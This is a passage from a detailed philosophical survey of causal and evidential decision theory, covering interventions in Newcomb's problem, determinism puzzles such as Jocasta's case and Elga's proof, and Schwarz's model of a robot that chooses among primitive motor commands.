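A two-boxer can accept that the woman is probably not intervening and still advise her to take both boxes. As Stern presents this reply, a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors under consideration, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she should choose as though she is intervening, however likely it is that she isn't.

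Sometimes a person can sensibly ignore a possibility when deciding what to do. In the experiment with the numb arm, if the stimulator was in control, the woman's decision made no difference to what her hand did. She could ignore that possibility without a special principle to justify it, because it added the same amount to the value of each option and so cancelled out when she compared them.

It doesn't cancel in Newcomb's problem. Even if the woman isn't intervening, she will take one box if she decides to take one and both if she decides to take both. Stern relies on the philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued that deciding what to do would be pointless only if she would do the same thing whatever she decided. As long as she doesn't know what she will do, and will do what she decides, she has possibilities to rule out, which Stern thinks is enough for her to have a decision to make.

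By her own estimate, following the advice would also lose her a lot of money. Suppose she is 1% confident that she is intervening. If she is, taking both boxes gains her $1,000, which adds $10 to her expected payoff. If she isn't, it loses her an average of $979,000, which subtracts about $969,000. The two-boxer is asking her to ignore the possible loss because her choice would not be genuine if she weren't intervening, but she would still lose the money.

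Stern has another argument for people who still think a choice must be an intervention. If Moriah is highly confident that she is intervening, everyone should agree that she ought to deliberate. On the two-boxer's view, however, we could say only that she is *probably* in a position where she ought to deliberate. And if she should deliberate, it is hard to see why she should ignore a doubt that affects how likely the outcomes are.

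The original argument for two boxes is a stronger reply for a causal theorist, and it applies even if the woman isn't intervening. But that argument doesn't depend on which choices are genuine, and anyone who accepts it doesn't need *p*.

### Whether interventions are needed at all

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that causal theorists would do better without the concept of an intervention. One problem is that an agent may have no interventions available. The predictor may be fallible only because it sees imperfect signs of her disposition, while the disposition itself fully determines her choice. No outside cause then affects the choice, but she still has to make it. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and few people think robots have a will that escapes causation.

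Even when there are outside causes, they may be the wrong kind. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the woman's muscles sometimes make her take one box or both. The fluctuations are independent of the prediction, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But she doesn't control them. Like the random jolt to the barometer, they are independent of earlier causes but aren't anyone's action. By conditioning on them, she learns what to expect if her muscles twitch, not if she decides. So *p* has to be her credence that her own decision is independent, which may be much lower than her credence that something independent moved her hand.

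Schwarz's remaining objection develops Stern's point about the two meteorologists, that uncertainty about chances can make unconnected events evidence for each other. Suppose a woman thinks that her chance of intervening to smoke and her chance of getting cancer are either both 90% or both 10%, and she considers these two hypotheses equally likely. On each hypothesis the two events are independent. Her credence in cancer starts at 50%. If she conditions on intervening to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she would act on this correlation even though she is certain that smoking has no effect on cancer.

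Stern's rule avoids the problem by weighting the causal hypotheses by the credences she had before choosing. Schwarz replies that once causal theorists weight hypotheses this way, they no longer need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, they can treat "the million is there" and "the million isn't there" as two causal hypotheses. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under each hypothesis, so it is worth $1,000 more on average whatever *p* is, and the threshold of 979/980 disappears.

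The threshold therefore depends on what counts as a causal hypothesis. Schwarz finds it natural to say that the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance by the time the woman chooses. Stern's hypotheses leave the contents open and allow their probability to depend on her intention. In his later paper, he explains that a causal model must allow correlations between past and present variables, which it couldn't do if it gave every past event a chance of 0 or 1.

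Both ways of setting up the problem make the same assumptions about what the predictor did and what might have caused the woman's choice. They differ over whether she should hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing her options, which is what causal and evidential theorists already disagreed about. So knowing exactly how likely she was to be intervening would settle what she should do only if she had already rejected Schwarz's way of dividing up the possibilities.

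### Crystal balls and birthweights

In the cases so far, a chooser certain that she was intervening could ignore what her choice indicated about the past. She can't always do so if she already knows something about the choice's effects.

Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to agents who have crystal balls or meet time travellers. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates the method with a woman who would enjoy smoking but fears lung cancer. An oracle tells her that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that her lungs will blacken. It seems she may as well smoke. On Hitchcock's approach, she first treats her choice as an intervention and then conditions on the news. Her risk of cancer depends only on whether her lungs blacken, so it is the same whether or not she smokes.

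The order matters. If she conditioned on the news first, in a model where nobody was intervening, she would learn only that her lungs were going to blacken by default. When she then considered intervening, she could still prevent this in the model by not smoking.

Hitchcock also discusses a case of Egan's in which someone with a time machine knows that the Library of Alexandria burned down. She can send fire engines back to save the whole library or go back and steal a single book. Hitchcock models three possible outcomes: no books survive, one does, or all do. The time traveler's knowledge of history rules out only the last, so stealing a book can still succeed.

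The method fails when the known effect has another cause that the agent cares about. For example, the oracle told Stern's pregnant woman to expect an underweight baby, which either smoking or a genetic condition could cause. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 babies have the condition and all 100 are underweight. Among the other 900, 90 are underweight if their mothers don't smoke and 450 if their mothers do.

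| | Babies with the condition | Other underweight babies | Chance of the condition, given low weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't smoke | 100 | 90 | 100/190 (53%) |
| She smokes | 100 | 450 | 100/550 (18%) |

Before the oracle spoke, the chance of the condition was 10% whether she smoked or not. Now it is 18% if she smokes and 53% if she doesn't, even if she is certain that her choice is an intervention. The Causal Markov Condition allows this because her choice and the baby's genes have a common effect, or *collider*, that she already knows about. If she maximises expected utility conditional on her intervention, she may still take up smoking.

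Stern repairs this by treating the known effect as the result of an intervention too. The woman reasons as though something unrelated to her choice and the baby's genes had made the baby underweight. The low weight is then no evidence about its usual causes, so the chance of the condition is 10% whatever she does, and she has no reason to smoke.

This gives the causal theorist's answer, but the woman shouldn't believe the 10% figure. The oracle has told her that the baby will be underweight, which makes the condition much more likely unless she smokes. Stern accepts that she has reason to believe her choice might cause the low weight. He says only that she should ignore this possibility when deciding, because a choice isn't genuine if she already knows one of its effects.

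Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that is caused by future events, which distinguishes an oracle's report from an ordinary forecast. According to Stern, Gallow applies the repair to agents who are certain that their foreknowledge comes from the choice they are making. Stern answers that such agents aren't making a genuine choice, so it doesn't matter what they do. This is the two-boxer's reply again, and it has the same weakness, because a pregnant woman who believes the oracle still has to decide whether to smoke, and she will do what she decides.

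## Choosing when nothing may be up to the chooser

The pregnant woman could at least count on doing what she decided to do. Someone else might doubt even that, because she suspects that her life will turn out the same whatever she decides, or that the distant past has already settled what she will decide. The familiar advice is to act as though things were up to her, because she loses nothing by doing so if they aren't.

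### Acting as though one had control

Let *q* now stand for her credence that she has control, meaning that the outcome depends on which option she decides on. Let C(*A*) be the value of option *A* if she has control, and let N be the value of what will happen anyway if she doesn't. Then

U(*A*) = *q* × C(*A*) + (1 − *q*) × N.

Option *B* has the same second term, so the difference between the two options is

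U(*A*) − U(*B*) = *q* × [C(*A*) − C(*B*)].

If *A* is better than *B* when she has control, it is better overall for every *q* above zero. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that anything is up to her should therefore rank her options as if she were certain of it. The woman with the numb arm could ignore the stimulator for the same reason.

The second term cancels only if it is the same for both options. Suppose that she pays $10 to pull a lever, whether or not it is connected to anything, and receives $100 if it is. Pulling is worth 100*q* − 10 dollars, so she should pull only if *q* is more than 0.1. At 5%, acting as though she had control would lose her $5 on average. A heavy drinker who suspects that his efforts to stop make no difference is in the same position if the efforts are unpleasant.

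Evidential theorists have another reason not to cancel. Suppose the lever is connected to nothing, and pulling it costs $1. If the woman has control, she should leave it alone. But suppose that if she doesn't have control, a gene settles whether she pulls, and the people it causes to pull are also healthier, by an amount worth $20 to her after subtracting the $1. If pulling is no evidence about whether she has control, then on the evidential calculation it is better by

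(1 − *q*) × 20 − *q* × 1,

which is positive if *q* is less than 20/21, or about 95%. A causal theorist still cancels the cases without control, because nothing she decides would change her genes. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem for someone unsure whether she is intervening.

The advice resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because a believer gains everything if God exists and loses little if not. *Wagering with wisdom on will and worth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies an abstract version of the wager to free will and argues that endless debate about the metaphysics misses the point. Philosophers have a version in which people who believe free will is incompatible with determinism can justifiably bet that determinism is false, as long as it might be false and such freedom is worth wanting.

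The bet is harmless when the bettor has nothing to lose, as in the first calculation. It is less attractive for a judge who thinks offenders deserve to suffer only if they acted freely. If he bets that they did, they suffer whether or not he is right. His decision is like the lever that costs $10, except that the loss falls on the offenders instead of him. He therefore needs a good estimate of *q*, not just a positive one.

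### When the best option changes nothing

Controlling an outcome also differs from influencing it. Suppose a cut has a 90% chance of healing cleanly if a woman leaves it alone and a 60% chance if she puts a certain ointment on it. She should leave it alone. Doing so doesn't help the cut heal, but healing still depends on which option she takes, so she has control in the sense the argument requires.

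In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that evidential theory can't model cases of this kind, because it implies that an act is never optimal if the agent doesn't think it influences the outcome she wants. The cut example suggests why. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to use the ointment or not, her overall probability of healing is 75%, and leaving the cut alone raises it to 90%. The overall probability is always an average over her options, so the best option raises it unless she is already certain to take that option. In a theory that has only these probabilities, there is no way to distinguish an option that helps from one that merely avoids doing harm.

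Under evidential theory, she should still leave the cut alone. Vassend anticipates the reply that a correct recommendation is enough, and answers that a complete theory of rational action should also capture why one act is better than another. Because the recommendation is correct, this objection is weaker than a case in which evidential theory recommends the wrong act. But it does show that the probabilities she gives her own acts can distort her view of what she influences, even when they don't distort her choice.

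### Jocasta and the laws of nature

So far, lacking control has meant that the woman's decision makes no difference. Determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time fix everything else that happens, raises a different problem. Solomon (2018), in *Decision: Impossible*, distinguishes decisions determined "in a fatalist way", so that deliberating makes no difference, from those determined through the agent's deliberation. In the second kind, she acts as she does because she thought about it, but the past determined what she would think.

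In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines a woman, Jocasta, who believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it obeys them. She wants only to tell the truth, so she should obviously say "yes".

To reach this verdict, a causal theorist has to work out what would have happened if she had said "no". If the laws hold and she says "yes", any possible history in which she says "no" must either break those laws somewhere or differ from the actual history at every moment. On the standard account of such conditionals, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, we consider the possible worlds closest to ours in which she says "no". These worlds match ours until shortly before she speaks, when a "small miracle" occurs, an inconspicuous violation of our laws.

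*Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft paper on the same problem, illustrates this with Richard Nixon's washing machine. If Nixon didn't press the button, the closest worlds in which he did are exactly like ours until, say, one extra neuron fires in his brain. To find out whether his clothes would have been ready, we follow the laws forward from there. This method is sensible in Nixon's case but fails in Jocasta's. In the worlds where she says "no", a small miracle has broken the laws she is being asked about, so "no" is true, and on Lewis's account she would have told the truth either way.

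Ahmed (2013) pointed out in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* that a slight doubt about the laws is then enough to favour "no". Suppose Jocasta expects to say "yes" and is 99% confident in the laws.

| | The laws hold (99%) | The laws don't hold (1%) | Chance of telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | True | False | 99% |
| "No" | Would have been true | Almost certainly true | Nearly 100% |

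It doesn't help if she expects to say "no". If the laws hold and she says "no", she is wrong, but "yes" would have been wrong too, because she could have said it only after a miracle that broke the laws. So "no" does as well as "yes" if the laws hold, and better if they don't. According to causal theory, she should therefore deny something she is almost certain of.

The other possibility is to keep the laws and let the past vary. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, begins with a reader who might have blinked once more than she did. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws could not both have been the same if she had, although we would like to say that they would have been. In Dorr's view, the laws would still have held and all of history would have been different. On this view, Jocasta can say "yes" with confidence, because if she had said "no", the laws would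 have held and "no" would have been false.

But suppose somebody asks Jocasta whether some event took place long ago. She believes that it did, and it is one of the events that would have been different if she had said "no". Then "no" would again have been true, and a slight doubt about the event again makes "no" the better answer. Schwarz acknowledges that on Dorr's view Jocasta could hardly have evidence about such events. He replies that decision theory should still be able to advise her based on her beliefs, however she came to hold them.

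### A bet that loses whenever she takes it

The draft about Nixon develops the point with a bet. Billy has written down the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. He offers her a choice of two bets on it.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
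| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened 10 million years before Christ. Bet 1 pays more than Bet 2 if the proposition is true and loses less if it is false, so causal theory recommends Bet 1. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes. But Suzie believes in determinism. If she takes Bet 1, the past must have determined that she would, so the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the proposition is true and she wins $1. Causal theory therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

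Solomon uses this case to argue that causal theory gives no answer. He divides the possibilities according to what the past determined, including the possibility that it determined nothing.

| | Determined to take Bet 2 | Determined to take Bet 1 | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Bet 1 | Impossible | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |
| Takes Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Impossible | Loses $10 |

Causal theory weights each column by its probability before the choice, because Suzie can't influence which column she is in. Evaluating Bet 1 therefore requires a value for the case in which she is determined to take Bet 2 but takes Bet 1 anyway, and that case is impossible. The problem arises whenever she gives some positive probability to being determined and cares about something that depends on whether she is, even if she isn't convinced of determinism.

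Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, had reached a similar conclusion. He describes a causal theorist's deliberation as asking which choice would be better news to Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of the choice. If determinism holds, Fred already knows what the choice will be, so it makes no sense to ask what he would think of the alternative. Pruss infers that an agent who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate.

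### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no decision theory of the usual kind can handle the laws and the past together. Such theories rank options by expected utility, using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she takes the option. They differ in how they make that supposition. Lewis's causal theory averages over hypotheses about what depends on the option, and Elga's proof covers both this method and the evidential one.

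He uses two decisions. In each, a woman either raises her hand or keeps it down. She is fairly confident that D, a set of deterministic laws, is true. In the first decision, raising her hand is a bet that D is true and keeping it down is a bet that D is false, so she should raise it.

The second decision concerns a proposition H, that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She greatly wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Because she can't affect the state of the world in 1900, her decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem. H corresponds to the million, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. A causal theorist should want her to keep it down.

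Write P_R for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_N for her probabilities on the supposition that she doesn't. If she is to keep her hand down in the second decision however small her preference for doing so, raising it must not make H more probable. We can then compress Elga's proof into one line:

P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D).

The first step holds because if D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to it, so H is true. The middle step is the requirement from the second decision. The last step holds because D and H together entail that she raises her hand, so if she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. But she prefers raising her hand in the first decision only if P_R(D) is *greater* than P_N(not D).

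For example, suppose she is 90% confident of D and holds this fixed when she compares her options. H then has a probability of at least 90% if she raises her hand and at most 10% if she doesn't. If she gets a million dollars if H is true and $1,000 for keeping her hand down, raising it is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000. She would have to raise it, which is equivalent to taking one box. Elga also shows that she can hold both D and H fixed only if her credence in D is no more than 50%.

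In a 2014 post, *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz identifies the source of the trouble. Causal theorists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever she can't influence. She can't influence the past or the laws, but together they entail her own choice, which she does influence.

### What causal theorists could give up

Elga describes several ways out, each with a drawback, and says that as a causal theorist he wishes he didn't have to choose. One is to say that the woman has causal influence over the laws. This is more plausible if laws are only summaries of everything that happens, since her choice is one of the things they summarise. But then Jocasta's "no" would be correct because, by saying it, she would bring about an exception to the laws. Few people will find that easier to accept than the original problem.

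Others don't hold the past fixed in every case. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, the philosopher Boris Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. If Suzie is sure of determinism, then when she evaluates Bet 1 she assumes that the past allowed her to take it, so it loses $1. When she makes the same assumption about Bet 2, it wins $1, so she should take Bet 2.

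This seems the right answer for Suzie, but it also affects Newcomb's problem. If a chooser is certain that the past settled her choice, assuming that the past allows her to take one box amounts to assuming that she will take one box. Evidential theorists reason this way, and it leads her to take one box. The more confident she is that her choice was settled in advance, the closer she comes to evidential theory. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson hoped to avoid this with a theory that also excludes combinations of acts and circumstances forbidden by the laws, but is meant to recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon grants that the theory handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it always recommends both boxes.

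A third group changes how an agent should suppose an option. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren tie certain conditionals to facts about the actual world. When Jocasta says "no", she is answering a question about the laws of this world, and a miracle in some other world wouldn't make her answer true. This handles the bet on the laws but can't by itself handle Suzie's bet, because Billy's proposition already refers to the actual laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if she had chosen differently. Causal theorists want to say this, but Schwarz's point shows that the account has to stop people from combining those two claims and drawing the obvious conclusion about what she chose.

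An agent could also hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. Elga thinks this approach is worth exploring, and McNamara's *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (2024) develops a theory of this kind. The approach matches how people think about each bet separately, but Elga worries about decisions that combine the two, where it isn't obvious what to hold fixed.

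*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) accepts both of Elga's verdicts but disputes the assumption that the woman brings the same probabilities to both decisions. Fusco treats the laws as a nearly perfect predictor. As the woman becomes more inclined to raise her hand, she becomes more confident that the laws predicted it. She leans towards raising it in the first decision and keeping it down in the second, so her credence in H differs between the two, and Elga's two requirements apply to different probabilities. This leaves causal theory largely unchanged. But it depends on her having a credence about her own act and revising it while she deliberates, as in Skyrms's model, and Spohn and Levi said she can't rationally do this.

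### Leaving determinism out

Solomon's own solution in his 2018 talk is closer to the advice we began with. He thinks Suzie should leave out the possibility that the past determines her choice and treat the choice as an intervention. Assigning different probabilities to the columns would sacrifice the argument for taking both boxes. Filling in the impossible cells with what *would* happen if she defied the past would mean caring about worlds she is certain aren't actual.

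To justify leaving determinism out, Solomon has the chooser treat how to represent her choice as a second decision. If her choice isn't determined, leaving determinism out makes her probabilities more accurate. If it is determined fatalistically, it doesn't matter what she leaves out. But if it is determined through her deliberation, her decision about how to represent it must be determined too, so she needs a third decision about how to represent the second, and so on. Solomon thinks she can stop the regress only by assuming that none of these decisions is determined in this way.

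The second step repeats the cancelling argument, which works. But the regress doesn't justify ignoring the remaining possibility, because needing an assumption to finish reasoning is no evidence that it is true. Ignoring that possibility can also lose money. If Suzie is certain that her choice is undetermined, she takes Bet 1 and loses $1 instead of $10. But if *r* is her probability that it is determined, and *r* is the same whichever bet she takes, Bet 2 is worth *r* × 1 − (1 − *r*) × 10, which is more than −1 once *r* exceeds 9/11, or about 82%. At 99%, Bet 2 is worth 89 cents and Bet 1 still loses a dollar. These cases don't cancel, because her winnings in them depend on what she decides.

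Jocasta's case is worse. If she leaves out the possibility that the past determines her answer, she leaves out the laws she was asked about, because those laws imply that it does. She would have to answer "no", although all her evidence favours the laws. Schwarz objects more generally that if agents have to see their options as undetermined interventions, every rational agent should deny determinism, whatever the evidence. Solomon leaves open whether the assumption he recommends for making decisions should affect what an agent believes. Keeping it out of her beliefs wouldn't help Jocasta, because she is deciding what to say is true. Ahmed concluded from his case about the laws that causal theory could avoid the problem only with a modification that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody is free if determinism is true, and he took this as a reason to reject causal theory.

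### Does deliberating require open options?

Solomon welcomes the connection with incompatibilism. His solution fits *deliberation-incompatibilism*, the view that someone can't rationally deliberate about a set of options if she believes her decision among them is already determined.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen supplied both claims behind this problem. His *consequence argument* says that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these entail everything a person does, she has no choice about that either. He also held that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that she can do it. His example is a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but has no idea which. The man can't deliberate about which door to leave by, although he could presumably deliberate about which handle to try.

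Even if van Inwagen is right about the man, the reason may have nothing to do with determinism. The philosopher Derk Pereboom holds that a deliberator needs only to regard it as unsettled which option she will take, and to believe that if she judged an option best, she would take it for that reason. The man fails the second condition because he believes that one of the doors wouldn't let him out even if he judged it best. Jocasta meets both conditions before she has made up her mind, even if she is certain that her answer is determined. Dana Nelkin similarly thinks that a rational deliberator must believe her deliberation will explain her decision, and a determinist can believe this.

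These conditions are close to the ones Stern took from Dummett for Newcomb's problem, and they fit the cases better than deliberation-incompatibilism does. Suzie can see that Bet 2 wins and Bet 1 loses. It would be odd to tell her she can't rationally use this knowledge because she believes something in 10 million BC settled whether she would. The draft that describes her bet also argues that if she is free to take either bet, deliberating has some point, and causal theory should then be able to advise her.

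Pereboom's conditions explain how she can deliberate, but not what she should hold fixed while she compares an option she will take with one she won't. Schwarz argues that a compatibilist account of freedom doesn't settle this, because the puzzle is about having more than one option, not about whether she acts freely. Indeterminism wouldn't help much either, because people don't ordinarily think of a choice as the result of a chance process. When they wonder what somebody should do, they aren't wondering how a random event in her brain should turn out. They seem to assume that her choice is neither determined nor random. Schwarz thinks this is hardly credible as a claim about the physical world, though it may describe how an agent has to represent its own options.

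## A robot whose options are fixed by its design

People tend to treat their choices as interventions from outside the causal order, although they know that choices have causes. In the paper that contains Jocasta's case, Schwarz explains this habit as a side effect of a sensible way to build an agent. Such an agent would not need to ask, while choosing, whether an option counted as its own act or whether it was able to do it. He reaches this design through the example of a doctor who is wrong about what she can do.

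### From the drug to the packet to the will

In a 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill doesn't know which is which and can't find out. She should give him drug A, even though one of the others would be better.

Schwarz adds that someone has secretly thrown away drug A and filled its packet with the lethal drug. Jill can no longer give the patient drug A, so it seems wrong to say she ought to. Yet she has the same information as before, and the "ought" in question is supposed to depend only on her information. Schwarz answers that in both versions she ought to give the patient whatever is in the packet marked A. Her information didn't rule out a swap even in Jackson's version.

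How Jill's options are described can change what she should do. Suppose that relieving the rash is worth 1, leaving it alone is worth 0 and killing the patient is worth −20,000, and that there is a 0.01% chance that the packet holds the lethal drug. If her option is "give drug A", it is worth 1, because a patient who receives drug A doesn't receive the lethal drug. If her option is "give what is in the packet", it is worth 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about −1, so she should leave the rash alone.

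Jill can know that she can do what a description says without that being one of her options. She knows she can cure the patient, because one of B and C would do it. But if "cure the patient" were one of her options, it would be better than all the others, even though she doesn't know which packet to open.

"Give what is in the packet" has the same weakness as "give drug A". The packet could be empty, or Jill could have undiagnosed epilepsy and be about to lose control of her arms. So perhaps her option is only to *try* to open the packet. If we keep narrowing the option in this way, we end with what Schwarz calls *willing*, an act that the agent can be certain of performing as soon as she decides on it. In everyday conversation we ignore seizures and swapped drugs, so we can usually say that a doctor should give a drug without being misunderstood.

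One way to try to avoid the retreat is to define options differently. David Lewis defined a person's options as the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, provided that they cover all the possibilities without overlapping. *What are our options? (again)*, a post on Schwarz's website, tests this definition on Bob, who suspects that a button is a light switch. He is right, so he can make it true that he presses a light switch, or that he leaves a light switch alone. Both propositions are more detailed than "press" and "don't press". But neither covers the possibility that the button does something else, and Bob can't make that possibility true. He therefore has no options on Lewis's definition.

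Trying has a different problem, which Schwarz (2020) illustrates in *Objects of Choice* with a marksman from Richard Jeffrey's work. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so in effect chooses among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "He tries to hit the target" is true of nearly all of them. A list of forces would distinguish them, but he wouldn't recognise his own choice from it, or know how to win a prize offered for choosing one particular combination.

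### Motor commands

Schwarz then turns to the design of a robot. An electrical signal that normally raises the robot's left arm will press the arm against a wall if the robot is next to one. That may be useful or harmful, and the robot may not know whether the wall is there. The obvious approach, which is to find out which signal raises the arm and have the robot send it whenever raising the arm would serve its goals, therefore goes wrong when the robot is next to a wall.

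A better design gives the robot a list of primitive *motor commands*, X1, X2, X3 and so on, as its options. When it chooses a command, the corresponding signal goes to its motors. Its database contains beliefs about what each command is likely to do, for example that X2 normally raises the left arm, but presses it against an obstacle if one is in the way. X2 is a label that the robot uses in its calculations. It doesn't mean "I raise my arm" or "I send a current down this wire", and only probabilities connect it to events in the world.

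The 2020 paper puts this in terms of probability theory. A *control state* is an internal state that directs the agent's behaviour. For each control state X, Schwarz adds a new proposition X* to the things that have probabilities for the agent. X* is logically independent of every ordinary proposition about the world. When the agent chooses X*, its probability becomes 1 and the control state X follows. The expected utility of X* is then

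EU(X*) = Σ U(O) × P(O | X*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. A causal theorist would replace P(O | X*) with the probability of O on the supposition that the agent chose X*.

Suppose a command for moving left always works on a clear, dry floor, works half the time on a slippery one and never works if a wall is in the way. The robot gives these three conditions probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If it chooses the command, its probability of moving left is 0.7 + 0.2 × ½ = 80%. If it sees someone mopping, it might change the three probabilities to 10%, 80% and 10%, and its probability of moving left would drop to 50%.

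Jeffrey suggested that an option simply is a gamble of this kind, such as moving left with probability 80% and staying put with probability 20%. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right, but it doesn't explain how the robot works out which gambles are available. An engineer could program in a formula, but the robot also has to learn when slippery floors stop it more often than the formula implies. If each command has a fixed label, the robot can try the command in different conditions and keep track of what happens.

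The labels also turn some doubts about options into doubts about effects. Suppose two wires get crossed, so that choosing X2 now sends the signal for X3. As far as the robot can tell, X2 has started to move a different limb, and it can learn this the same way it learned what X2 did before. It doesn't need the hypothesis that it is no longer doing what it chooses, though an engineer might describe the fault that way.

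### Why choices look uncaused

The robot has beliefs about the effects of its commands but none about their causes. Schwarz's reason for this is that agents shouldn't reason backwards from a choice to its causes. For example, suppose Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but he would be foolish to hire it on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. Likewise, a robot that associated X2 with a pleasant past might choose X2 for the sake of that past, which it can't affect.

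The simplest way to prevent this is to leave the causes of the robot's commands out of its database. The commands would then seem to the robot to come from outside the world's causal structure. It wouldn't think of them as random, because a chance process would also be an origin.

When the robot chooses X2, its decision module actually sends a current and updates the database, and these events have causes like any others. Schwarz accepts that the commands are fictions, and that human willings are too if evolution has designed people along similar lines. He thinks we may have to keep using them, because the accurate alternative is to describe the agent as a physical system, and nobody could deliberate that way. On this account, the feeling that a choice comes from nowhere reflects a gap in how the agent represents the choice and is not evidence about physics.

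The design also avoids the circularity in Ortega's barometer example, where the visitor's change of belief came from the classification it was supposed to justify. The robot doesn't infer the classification, because the process that selects a command also records it before any movement occurs. Textbooks also build in a split between actions and observations, but here the label "my action" applies only to commands. If somebody bumps the robot's arm, the movement is an observation.

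But the design doesn't establish that an agent *ought* to ignore the causes of its choices. Schwarz says we wouldn't want a robot to be guided by a past it can't influence, but an evidential theorist would disagree. An engineer who expected the robot to face Newcomb's predictor might want it to treat its choice as evidence about the prediction, and so take one box. She could still use motor commands as the robot's options, since the formula for expected utility allows a command to be correlated with earlier events. In the 2020 paper, Schwarz leaves open whether his model vindicates the idea that choices are interventions. The argument for primitive commands is therefore stronger than the argument for having no beliefs about their causes.

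### Demons and phobias

The robot also assumes that all its commands are available. The standard challenge comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined someone able to monitor an agent's deliberation and prevent a particular choice. In Schwarz's version, if a demon would stop the robot from choosing X2, then X2 is unavailable, and the robot may not know this. A person can't conclusively rule out such a demon either, so a person's options aren't certain to be available even if they are willings rather than acts.

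Schwarz replies that the robot would have little use for such a doubt. Suppose it would like to choose X2 but suspects that a demon would prevent it. We might advise it to *try* to choose X2. Trying would then be the real option, but a demon might prevent that as well, and the robot would have to try to try. The same doubt arises at every level, so the robot may as well stop at the first level.

Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, and that anyone who tries to do something also tries to try. If so, a demon that prevented someone from trying would also prevent her from trying to try, so she couldn't fall back on that instead. It doesn't follow, however, that people can always try. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, constructs counterexamples to classical decision theory in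 which an agent may be unable even to try to perform an action. He proposes applying the theory to "conditional policies" instead of to ordinary actions.

Schwarz's reply works if the demon only blocks the choice and lets the agent choose again, because the agent then loses nothing by trying the best command first. It fails if the attempt itself can harm the agent. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a demon will strike her dead if it sees that she is about to decide to turn left. Turning left is otherwise worth 1, turning right is worth 0 and death is worth −100. If she sets about deciding to turn left, she can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so she should turn right. But in the usual calculation we assume that she *does* decide to turn left. This means no demon stopped her, so the probability of death is zero and turning left is worth 1.

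In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Schwarz admits that merely suspecting such a demon causes this problem. He is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. This limits his case, because the woman must treat the availability of her own decision as a hypothesis to reason sensibly about her situation. The doubt is useless only as long as nothing in the agent's surroundings reacts to the beginnings of a choice.

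Phobias are a more ordinary challenge. Many philosophers think that someone with a severe fear of spiders can't will to touch one. A person may not know how severe her fear is, so she may not know what she can will. Schwarz doubts this account. He thinks that fear makes the act very unattractive, and that the person could will to touch the spider but doesn't want to. In the robot's terms, the command would still be on the list, but with a terrible expected result.

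This account predicts that she would touch the spider if enough depended on it. If some people wouldn't, however much they wanted to, they would be more like the agent with the demon. But such a person would usually lose little by trying to touch the spider and failing, so she could ignore her doubt about whether she could do it when deciding what to do.

### Options that an agent can be wrong about

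Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, stops the retreat earlier than Schwarz, at decisions. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden concludes that something can be an option for a person only if she believes she can do it. He adds that she must actually be able to do it, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Without this last condition, Jane and a double who shares all her beliefs but would fail to cross might have to do different things, and neither could tell.

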